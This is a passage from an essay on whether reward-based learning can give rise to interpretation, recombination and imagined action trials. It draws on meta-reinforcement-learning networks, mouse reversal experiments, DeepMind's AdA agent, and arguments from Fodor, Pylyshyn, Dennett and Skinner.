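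*Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of interpretation emerging in recurrent networks trained by temporal-difference learning to predict reward after two cues. In a stable version of the task, the same cue always brought reward. In the other version, the cues repeatedly swapped roles, which created two kinds of block, one for each rewarded cue. The networks were not told about the two kinds, and at first they relearned the values slowly after each swap. Later, their activity between trials came to differ according to which cue currently brought reward, and as it did, they began to revise both values much faster. When Lee and colleagues then froze the weights, the networks trained with swaps could still revise their values, but those trained on the stable task could not.

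Mice went through a similar change. On their first day with a stable task, they took about 80 trials to adjust their licking to a rewarded odour, but after practice with reversals they took 2.4 trials. Injecting part of the amygdala with a drug that blocks changes in the strength of connections between neurons impaired the early learning but had no effect on the practised reversals. Silencing the same region impaired performance on both tasks, so the experienced mice were still using it.

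The networks formed a distinction that no designer had given them, which reward can't produce if the argument is right. But they received the two cues as separate inputs, and they only predicted reward and made no choices. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that makes decisions based on context. Reward-driven learning organized its units into groups that excited their own members and inhibited other groups, a structure nobody had specified.

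Something must come before reward, such as a camera or a network capable of remembering, and that part of the argument remains true. But a system can have these without already having the categories. Reward may even affect what gets into the categories, since, according to Haas, it guides what people look at and attend to.

### Familiar parts in new arrangements

Recombination is a harder test. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same structure. They said a theory of the mind must explain why these abilities go together. They doubted that neural networks could account for this without simply implementing a system of structured symbols, since a network might learn to handle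 one arrangement and not the other.

The closest evidence from agents trained by reward is in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). The agent, AdA, sees a simulated three-dimensional world through its own camera and receives a goal. Objects in this world follow special rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers hide some of the rules, so AdA has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

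AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, then attempted 1,000 new tasks with its weights frozen. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of them. In one task that the researchers examined closely, it tried different pairs of objects, hit dead ends, found a pair that worked, and went straight for that pair on later attempts. It must therefore treat a black cube as useful in one task and as something to avoid in another, depending on what it has just found out. This is good evidence that AdA passes the tests of context and reclassification, in a much richer environment than a fruit machine.

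AdA also partly passes the test of recombination, because the new tasks combined familiar objects, goals and kinds of rule in new ways. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its typical score improved with practice about as quickly as human players' did, though the humans reported a lag in the controls. But AdA couldn't solve a task, solved by people, that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world, but it had handled objects of every kind, and a systematic thinker with that experience should have been able to use one as a tool.

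AdA's overall scores can't show whether it is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The 1,000 new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. AdA may therefore have succeeded because it had trained on tasks similar to almost all of the new ones. A more informative test would be to swap the roles of two objects in a hidden rule in tasks that AdA solves, and see whether it still succeeds. If it failed many of the swapped versions, it would lack the connection between related abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

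Much of what AdA can do comes from reward, but not all of it. AdA learned to predict its rewards, its values and its own actions, but it wasn't trained to predict what its camera would show. For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, it also imitated a smaller agent, which had itself learned from reward. The designers gave AdA a memory that lets it look back over past experience, and an ordinary recurrent network didn't adapt to these tasks. They also used a program to pick tasks at the edge of AdA's abilities.

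Researchers have begun to train language models in a similar way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and then tests it on others, such as Mastermind, but the model's pretraining text may already have described both games.

### Trying out actions inside the head

Interpretation can happen before a stimulus arrives. In 1975 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the law of effect can operate on candidate actions that an agent tries out inside its head. After losing on the left arm, the rat might imagine "left", "safe" and "right" in turn, score them 0.32, 0.6 and 0.68, and perform only the last, so it would lose no pellets by testing the worse options.

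Skinner might not have objected to the general idea of inner trials, since he treated thinking as covert behaviour. But an inner trial is useful only if its score helps predict what would happen if the agent really acted. The trial must therefore stand for the action and its likely result, which makes it a representation. Dennett's proposal keeps the law of effect, but in a form that requires inner states.

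Skinner's complaint that inner causes only postpone the explanation is also less serious here. Choosing the highest of three scores takes no intelligence, and past reward can explain how the rat came to have the scores. Scoring an action in a situation the rat has never been in needs more explanation. The rat would have to work out what the action was likely to lead to, rather than just read a number from a table.

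Dreamer, the agent with a built-in world model, carries out Dennett's proposal almost literally, because predicted reward strengthens actions it has only imagined. This passes the test of independence, but Dreamer's designers built in the imagining. The Sokoban agent, which revises its planned paths before moving any box, comes closer to having learned this process from reward, although it can see the board the whole time.

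When Lee and colleagues lengthened the pause between trials, the network state that encoded which cue was being rewarded began to drift, and so did the difference between the two values. Mice that had learned to expect reversals also lost track after a five-minute pause, while those trained on the stable task remembered for eight days. The networks held an interpretation for a while without a stimulus but did nothing more with it. A better test would be to show a reward-trained agent a puzzle, blank its input for a few seconds, and see whether its next move is better than it would have been without the wait.
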